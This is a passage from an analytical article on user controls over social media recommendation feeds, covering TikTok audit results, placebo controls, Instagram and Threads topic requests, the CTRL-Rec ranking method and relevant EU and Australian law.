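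But there were only two accounts for each behaviour. The significance test treated the 400 videos as independent observations, although they came from two feeds, and videos in one feed depend on what came before. One unusual feed could have changed the result considerably.

Kaplan and colleagues then ran fifteen larger tests, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each run, they trained an account on the topic by searching for it and watching the results, then cloned the account four times. Two clones skipped topic videos, and two watched them before clicking "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared over the next 200 videos. Clicking worked significantly better than skipping in three cooking runs, three fitness runs and four betting runs. In the other five runs, the difference was not significant.

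None of the clones in this stage kept watching the topic, so these runs only compare clicking with skipping. The 84 percent reduction compared with continued watching comes from the first cooking test alone.

### When the unwanted topic came back

In the last stage, one account from each pair kept skipping or clicking for another 200 videos. The other stopped rejecting the topic and went back to watching every video on it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a "relapse" if the second account got significantly more topic videos than the first.

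| Topic | Relapses after clicking "Not Interested" | Relapses after skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fitness | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All | 5 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Earlier clicks therefore seem to have given more protection than earlier skips. With five runs per topic, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

Press accounts of the audit could easily lead readers to conclude that a rejection on TikTok wears off unless the user keeps repeating it. The audit didn't test that, because no account stopped clicking "Not Interested" and then simply skipped the topic. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?*, from the researchers' own university, says rejected topics may return within minutes once users stop clicking, and mentions only further down that the accounts had gone back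 to watching those topics. Origo's *A TikTok egyik legfontosabb gombja nem is működik mindig?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, doesn't mention that they had.

A relapse also doesn't necessarily mean that the topic dominated the feed. Suppose the account that keeps clicking gets 10 cooking videos out of 200. On a standard two-sided test at the 99 percent level, its partner would count as relapsed with 25 cooking videos, or one in eight. With 24 it would not, even though that is more than twice as many as the first account got. So the ten runs without a relapse after clicking don't prove that the topic didn't return.

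### Whether watching again is a change of mind

Watching every cooking video to the end is about the strongest interest a person can show without pressing a button. Someone who rejected cooking videos while on a diet may be glad to have them back.

The same behaviour can come from someone whose wishes haven't changed. A man who has lost money on sports bets may click "Not Interested" because he knows he finds betting videos hard to resist. If one gets through and he watches it, he is acting as the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and doing what he was trying to prevent. A recommender that treats this as renewed interest cancels his request while he still wants and needs it.

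Suppose 100 people rejected a topic and later watched several videos on it, and 60 of them now want it back. Restoring the topic for everyone would also show it to the 40 who still don't want it. That is the better policy only if getting an unwanted topic is less than 1.5 times as bad as missing a wanted one. This may well be true of cooking but is unlikely to be true of betting, because the 60 can still search for betting videos, while some of the 40 could lose their savings.

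A recommender should therefore require stronger evidence before bringing back some topics than others. TikTok could let cooking videos return gradually as someone watches them, but bring back betting videos only after a deliberate act, such as searching for them or cancelling the earlier "show fewer like this" click. Watching whatever the feed plays next may not be deliberate. TikTok should rarely ask users whether they still want less betting, because the question reminds them of the subject.

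The audit can't show whether TikTok was wrong to bring the topics back, because automated accounts have no preferences. To find out, researchers would have to ask people who had rejected a topic and then watched it again.

### What automated accounts leave out

TikTok objects in general to sock-puppet audits, which test an app using automated accounts. When researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi used more than 300 such accounts to study political videos, the company replied that fake accounts don't reflect how people use the app, according to Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*.

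This is a good reason not to expect the same percentages in ordinary use. People like, share and comment on videos, follow creators, and find new interests that can replace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who saw no improvement after clicking, since a statistically significant change can still be smaller than a user expected. But the objection doesn't explain a difference between cloned accounts that had the same history and then behaved differently. The YouTube results also suggest that real users may get less out of the buttons than automated accounts do.

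Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found substantially different results. Small changes in the topics tested, or in how often the accounts acted, could also alter the findings. Data obtained under EU privacy law suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' explicit actions, so an auditor who finds that a button has no effect needs to check that the platform registered the click. This is less of a concern for Kaplan and colleagues' results, because their clicks usually had an effect.

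A better test would combine the strengths of these audits. Volunteers could first say what they wanted to see less of. Researchers could then randomly assign each volunteer a control and record their feed and what they watched for several weeks. This would let researchers tell whether a topic came back unprompted or after the volunteer had watched it again, and volunteers could say which of the returning topics they minded.

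### Who knows about the controls and who uses them

A button can only help people who know it exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and estimated that 44 percent of such users didn't know about the "Not interested" button. The estimate is based on 258 usable answers, weighted by age and sex to match the country's adult YouTube users, and has a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. It excludes people who answered "not sure", so the true figure may be slightly higher.

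| Button | Knew of it | Had used it against unwanted videos | Rated effectiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dislike" | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

The third column covers only people who knew of the button and had received unwanted recommendations, and the last column covers only those who had also used it. Most people who knew about "Not interested" used it, so making it easier to find would probably help. The best-known button was the one people used least often to deal with unwanted recommendations.

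Users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", which matches Mozilla's ranking but not the results from the automated accounts. Users may have rated it higher because it is easier to see whether a channel has gone than whether there are fewer videos on a topic.

Facebook's settings have been hard to find too. Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, asked 75 people which of 35 possible settings existed, and about half did no better than guessing. They also asked 36 people to find a sample of real settings, and everyone struggled with at least one. When the researchers guided them through the settings, however, 94 percent changed something. Guidance encourages people to try things, so this overstates what they would do alone, but it suggests that lack of interest isn't the only reason for low use.

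YouTube puts "Not interested" in a menu, and TikTok users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video to reach the same option. Mozilla's extension needed only one click. People who had its button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls, but individuals varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. When Mozilla left out people who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Excluding people based on the behaviour being measured can distort a comparison, so the doubling is plausible but not firmly established.

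Making feedback controls easier to reach doesn't get everyone to use them regularly. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's volunteers, roughly a third of those who had the button, rejected even one video, although they had all chosen to install an extension for the purpose. Most of the Kuaishou users never gave negative feedback either. A recommender therefore has to work reasonably well for people who never use the controls, and its designers can't treat a lack of feedback as approval.

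### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), participants were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, even ones that worked at random. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 American adults, who each browsed Twitter posts for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that looked the same but only shuffled the posts, and others had no slider. The earlier experiment had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest estimated difference between any two groups was 0.13 points. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability that someone felt in control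 from 8 to 12 percent, but only 28 percent of those given the fake slider used it.

The researchers suggest that the original slider may have been useful by accident, because participants in the earlier experiment saw ten posts at a time and moving the slider showed them posts they would otherwise have missed. In the new experiment, they could scroll instead. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason to doubt a large effect. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

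These sliders changed the feed immediately, while "show fewer like this" works slowly and invisibly. People who can't check whether a button works might believe in a broken one for longer, or might give up on one that works. Either way, satisfaction is a poor test of a control. The working slider hardly raised satisfaction either, so a platform that relied on such ratings could keep a fake control and remove a real one.

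Being able to check what a feed does may matter more to users than having extra controls. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a tool for designing feeds on the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare three versions of it. The participants' experience depended more on whether they could verify and repair what the feed did than on how many controls they had. The sample is small, but the result fits the high rating for "Don't recommend channel".

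Fake controls are more serious when people use them to escape something harmful. A lawsuit in New York alleges that TikTok gave some children and teenagers safety features that didn't work, in experiments that measured engagement and advertising revenue, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (2026). TikTok disputes the allegations. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reports that American senators have also questioned the company about an experiment that withheld a safety feature. A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of that test. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers behind the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labelled would violate the EU's Digital Services Act.

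Platforms need comparison groups to learn whether a control works. Mozilla's comparison group had a button that did nothing, but its participants had opted in to an experiment. A platform testing its ordinary users could instead give everyone a working button and vary how many similar videos each click removes. The platform would learn how much removing more videos helps, and everyone who asked for distressing videos to stop would have a button that worked.

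## Topic lists, written requests and legal rights to steer a feed

A click on "Not interested" doesn't specify what the user objected to, so the recommender has to infer it. With a topic list or a written request, users can name a category, ask for more or less of it, and sometimes set how long the change lasts. Someone whose wedding is over, for example, can delete "wedding dresses" from her list, whereas rejecting one video would leave it unclear whether she was tired of the dresses, the shop or the music.

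The recommender still has to determine which items belong in the category. For Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" to Instagram's topic list and was surprised by how quickly the feed adjusted, but the first clip tagged "snowboarding" showed skiing. That mistake hardly matters to someone who wants more winter sports, but a similar one could let a distressing video reach someone who has asked to stop seeing that topic.

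### What the platforms offer

Instagram's list is called "Your Algorithm". According to Social Media Today, the company began testing it on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, released it more widely there in December, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Instagram fills in the list from users' past activity, and they can remove topics, add others and enter what they want to see less of. Users can therefore see some of what the system has inferred about them and correct it before it fills their feeds.

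The list covers only topics. Gujarat Samachar's *Instagram is set to launch ‘your algorithm ‘feature* (2026) reports that Instagram expects to let users prioritise particular people and moods later. Until then, the list is little help to several of the people Hong interviewed about "Not interested", such as one who liked dance but not a certain dancer and another who liked the posts but not the hateful comments under them.

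The list also doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that users still want a chronological feed of those accounts. Instagram does have one, according to *Instagram Feed AI system*, published by its owner, Meta. That document describes a "Following" view with the newest posts first and no recommendations, and a "Favorites" list whose accounts get priority in the main feed. Instagram therefore offers some of what critics are asking for, but separately from the topic list.

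Controls that are hard to find get little use, and Instagram seems to accept this. In June 2026, its head, Adam Mosseri, showed designs that would open the topic list when someone pulls down the home screen, or offer topic choices between Reels. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, quotes his warning that some of these "might not work".

Facebook's version, which Meta announced in October 2026, adds written requests. After someone clicks "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what she liked or disliked, and she can answer in her own words. Meta promises in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will respond within the same session. Written answers address the main weakness of the click, since she can write "no more of this dancer" and keep the other dance videos. Meta's description omits how often Facebook asks and how much weight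 it gives her answer against everything else it has recorded about her.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook gives extra weight to topics a user adds, for a limited period. Without it, a recommender that relies on past behaviour has no basis for showing history lectures to someone who has never watched one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lecture scores 0.30 on predicted engagement, that a post needs 0.40 to appear, and that the extra weight adds 0.15. The lecture's score rises to 0.45, so it appears. When the extra weight runs out, lectures stay in the feed only if the user's behaviour has raised the prediction to at least 0.40. If she wanted lectures but kept choosing comedy after work, they disappear again. Some users would welcome that, but not those who added the topic because they didn't trust their own habits.

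On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), the request changes their feed for three days, and people can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. The feature started in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom. Threads' related "Your Algo" tool lets people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

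A short time limit works well for avoiding spoilers about a television series, but someone who has lost a pregnancy and wants baby videos to stop would have to repeat the request every few days. With Dear Algo, she would also have to make it in public.

The time limit may also affect requests for more of a topic differently from requests for less. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that if people engage with a lot of the posts they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. The effect of a request for more basketball can therefore outlast its three days, but a request for less produces no such evidence, because the user has fewer basketball posts to react to. Unless Threads counts the request itself as a lasting signal, the algorithm is likely to return to its old predictions when the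 request expires.

TikTok's keyword filters are closer to a block. The user lists words she doesn't want to see, and AI extends the filter to related ones, so she doesn't have to think of every synonym. This suits distressing topics better than a three-day request does. But a filter can only remove videos, and the AI may extend it to words that are only loosely related.

According to Jagran's Hindi article *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड*, YouTube began in October 2026 to let people in the United States who use it in English describe what they want, such as ten-minute workouts, and get a separate feed built from the description. Users without Premium can keep three such feeds and Premium members eight, and a feed expires if nobody opens it for 30 days. A separate feed works well for someone who wants more of a topic but is less useful to someone trying to avoid one, who may still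 see it on the ordinary home page.

### From a sentence to a ranking score

To act on a sentence such as "funny posts, but not mean ones", a platform has to judge every candidate item against it. A language model can do this well, but asking it about billions of posts for each new request would be far too slow and expensive. *CTRL-Rec*, by Carroll and colleagues, gets around this by having the language model do its judging in advance. In their version for films, the method has four steps:

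1. One language model invents requests of ten kinds, from moods for a single evening to permanent bans, for users in MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. Another model then scores how well randomly chosen films fit them. This gives 220,000 examples.
2. The examples train an encoder with two parts. One turns the user and her request into a list of numbers, **f**, and the other turns a film into a list of the same length, **g**. Training adjusts both so that **f** · **g** comes close to the language model's score.
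3. The system computes **g** for every film before anyone asks for anything.
4. When a request arrives, the system computes **f** once and multiplies it by all the stored lists, which is fast.

The result then enters the ranking formula beside the usual predictions of engagement:

score = engagement score + *w* × (**f** · **g**)

Here *w* is the weight on the request, which either the platform or the user could set. The request can also influence which items become candidates, whereas a tool that only reorders a feed can't add items that fit the request better.

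The researchers got better results when they ranked all the films twice, once by engagement and once by fit, and blended the two positions. They set *w* at 0.995, which left a weight of 0.005 for engagement. The user's history still affects the order because MovieLens has about 87,000 films, so positions in the engagement ranking can differ by tens of thousands. Suppose film A is 10th for fit and 30,000th for engagement, and film B is 100th for fit and 500th for engagement. A's blended position is 160 (0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 30,000) and B's is 102, so B comes first. The request narrows the choice to films that fit well, and the user's history helps to choose among them.

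In one of the paper's examples, the method correctly ranked two *Shrek* films first for "movies with a green ogre". The next three were *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, which have no green ogre, and the later *Shrek* films did not make the top five. The encoder only approximates the language model's judgments, so a good match can rank below a poor one.

### How well CTRL-Rec steers

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far filters and written requests could move a feed. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first user's top ten films resemble the second's. Genre and decade filters alone closed much of the gap. Adding written requests cut the remaining gap by about 30 percent for pairs with similar tastes and by up to about 45 percent for pairs with very different tastes. For example, if filters had reduced the gap from 100 to 40, requests could have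 reduced it to about 22.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a person would achieve. A language model wrote the requests while looking at the list of target films, which a real user wouldn't have. It revised the requests up to three times from each starting point, and the researchers kept the best result.

The second test therefore used people: nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests, so each person served as their own comparison. The order of the two versions varied to balance out practice and fatigue. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale.

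| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Control over recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% | No |

Nineteen people are enough to detect a difference as large as three points on a seven-point scale, so the finding that people could express themselves better is fairly reliable for film enthusiasts like these. One participant said he knew the "vibe" he wanted but couldn't have named a genre for it. The drop in films participants had already seen is also useful evidence, because it doesn't depend on their opinions of the tool.

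The claim that requests did not reduce engagement is much weaker. A study this small could easily miss a fall of several percentage points. "Engagement" here also meant clicking "Interested", which is a stated preference, so the result is not evidence of how long people would have watched or whether they would have come back. The participants could tell which version was new, and the researchers recruited partly through university channels and personal connections, so some participants may have been generous toward it.

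Looking for a film for eight minutes is also more like searching than like scrolling through a feed every day. The study can't show whether people would keep their requests up to date, or whether a request for less of something would keep working for a month. The language models were probably trained on text about most of these films, whereas a social network has to judge posts that are a few minutes old. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave requests about the whole feed, such as half friends and half news, to future work.

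### Blank boxes, editable profiles and switches

To use a blank text box, a user has to know what to ask for. In another line of research, on what Carroll and colleagues call "scrutable" recommenders, the system writes a description of the user's tastes that she can edit. Instagram's topic list is a simple version. Correcting a mistake is easier than composing a request, and the profile may reveal an inference she wouldn't have thought to object to. But people tend to edit what is already there. If the profile says "fitness" and her problem is with videos that make her feel bad about her body, deleting "fitness" also removes the yoga videos she likes, and nothing on the list describes the real problem.

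Other researchers offer switches for values such as "cheerful", "knowledge" or "tradition", and a language model reorders posts to match. Each switch takes one click, but the researchers choose the values and decide what "cheerful" means. Language models can also build a feed for the social network Bluesky from a description. The developers of one such tool concluded that people need to make small changes inside the feed, rather than having to build a feed as a separate chore. Facebook's follow-up questions allow roughly that kind of change.

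The best design probably combines these. The profile would show what the system has inferred about the user, the text box would let her add what the profile leaves out, and a short question after a click would reach her when she notices something wrong. She also needs to see how the system interpreted her input. Dear Algo labels posts that appear because of a request, and the labels, as Hayes describes them, are one of the better ideas in any of these products. Labels can't help with a request for less, because the posts it removes don't appear, so a weekly count would work better there, as it would for a click.

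### What a platform gains and loses

Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer. Meta told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Instagram in a single quarter. A control that helps people stop watching things they regret could reverse some of that increase, even if it made them like the service more.

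A control that reduces viewing lowers a platform's total immediately, while any gain from keeping users comes later. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* forecasts that people will spend an average of 17 minutes a day on Instagram in 2026. Suppose 1,000 users do so, and an effective control cuts this by 10 percent, to 15.3 minutes. Total viewing drops at once from 17,000 minutes a day to 15,300. Now suppose that 200 of these users would have quit within a year, and that the control keeps half of them. After a year, the platform has 13,770 minutes a day with the control (900 × 15.3) and 13,600 without it (800 × 17). The control has to keep at least 89 of the 200 for the platform to come out ahead. A two-week test would have shown a 10 percent loss, and the company would probably have dropped the control.

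Stated preferences are also valuable to advertisers. EMARKETER suggests that topic lists could give marketers deeper insight, and that some users will see them as a way to collect more data. This gives platforms a reason to welcome requests for more of a topic. "Show me more about running shoes" pleases the user, lengthens the visit and attracts a shoe company, while "Show me less, I'm here too much" might please the user but does neither of the other two. Consistent with this incentive, topic lists deal with what people see and hardly at all with how long they stay. Meta's *User Control* does list tools for managing time, but in a separate category from the controls over content.

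Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, doubts that such menus give people much freedom. In KJZZ's *Substack lets users take control over what they see* (2026), he discusses the newsletter platform Substack's new sliders for topics, post length and the amount of audio and video. They surprised him because companies that sell attention generally don't want users to have that much say. He also describes an "illusion of freedom", in which people choose from a vast menu while the platform still curates what they see. Substack may be less of an exception than he suggests, since it has earned its money mainly from a share of paid subscriptions, and readers who find what they want are more likely to subscribe.

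Platforms argue that recommendations made these apps worth using, and that controls give back some of what people lost. A text reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, with a link to a post by Mosseri, concedes that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting what they want. The main feeds of the big apps now consist mostly of accounts that users never chose to follow, but the text argues that each app would matter much less without this model. The argument has some merit. The users in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred Twitter's engagement ranking to a newest-first feed, and people can put only a small part of their tastes into words, so a recommender that followed only what users typed would work badly.

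But the critics' charge is serious only if the control fails to change what the user asked it to change, since everybody accepts that the platform still makes most of the choices. Outsiders can test this. They could clone a TikTok or Instagram account, as Kaplan and colleagues did, then remove a topic from one clone's list, click "Not interested" on the same topic in a second, and leave a third alone. They would need to count posts on that topic for several weeks, because a control with a temporary boost will look its best in the first few days.

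Data on use would also help. Research that Carroll and colleagues cite found that people rarely use the older controls, and Meta's announcements of Dear Algo and of Facebook's "Your Algorithm" give no usage figures for the new ones. The number of people who change something and still have the change in force a month later would be more informative than the number who open the list once, which would mainly make the controls look successful.

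Low use also limits what any control can achieve. Meta's *An Update on the Content We Recommend on Instagram in India* (2026) describes how the company tightened its default filters on sexually suggestive and violent content, which required no action from users. People in India now report recommended posts about half as often as they did a year earlier. There was no comparison group, so other things may have contributed to the fall, and reports are only a rough measure of what people dislike. Still, defaults reach everyone, so they are a good way to remove what nearly all users would reject. That leaves the controls for preferences that vary from person to person, such as whether to see more cooking posts.

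### What the law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main criteria that determine what they recommend and why some count more than others. They must also describe any options users have for changing those criteria. Platforms don't have to offer more than one way to order a feed, but if they do, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the app where the feed appears.

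Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer for each recommender at least one option that isn't based on *profiling*. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the obvious way to comply.

In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled on how Facebook and Instagram offered that option, in a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta. Users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched them back to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another section. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's choice in place, with penalties of €100,000 a day up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling came in summary proceedings, which are quick and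 provisional, but the principle that users don't really have a choice if they must repeat it every time they open the app is useful beyond chronological feeds.

Australia's parliament approved a similar right in late 2026. In a year's time, users will be able to opt out of the recommendation algorithm and see mainly posts from friends, family and pages they follow, according to The Standard's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). Lisa Harrison, a lecturer at Flinders University, told the paper that whether anyone would use the option was a separate question. Many may not, because opting out turns off recommendations on every topic. Someone who only wants to avoid betting videos would have to give up all other recommendations too, and might still see a friend's post about betting.

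Neither European article requires a platform to act on a request for less of a topic. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill would require platforms to honour the preferences that users state, but its effect would depend largely on how a court read "honour". A platform using CTRL-Rec's formula could set the weight *w* so low that requests never changed the order of a feed, and still truthfully claim that it took them into account. To close this loophole, the duty would have to cover results. A regulator could test compliance by running pairs of accounts with identical histories, asking for less betting content on one account in each pair, and checking that the topic falls by a set amount and stays down until the user withdraws the request.

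Such a rule is easier to justify for requests for less than for requests for more. A platform can always leave a video out, but it can't show more good videos about a village chess club than people have made. It might also have grounds to refuse some requests for more, such as dieting videos for someone with an eating disorder. Requests for less carry a smaller risk of harm, although a user who removes every opposing political view will have a narrower feed. The law could leave that choice to her, as it does her choice of newspaper.
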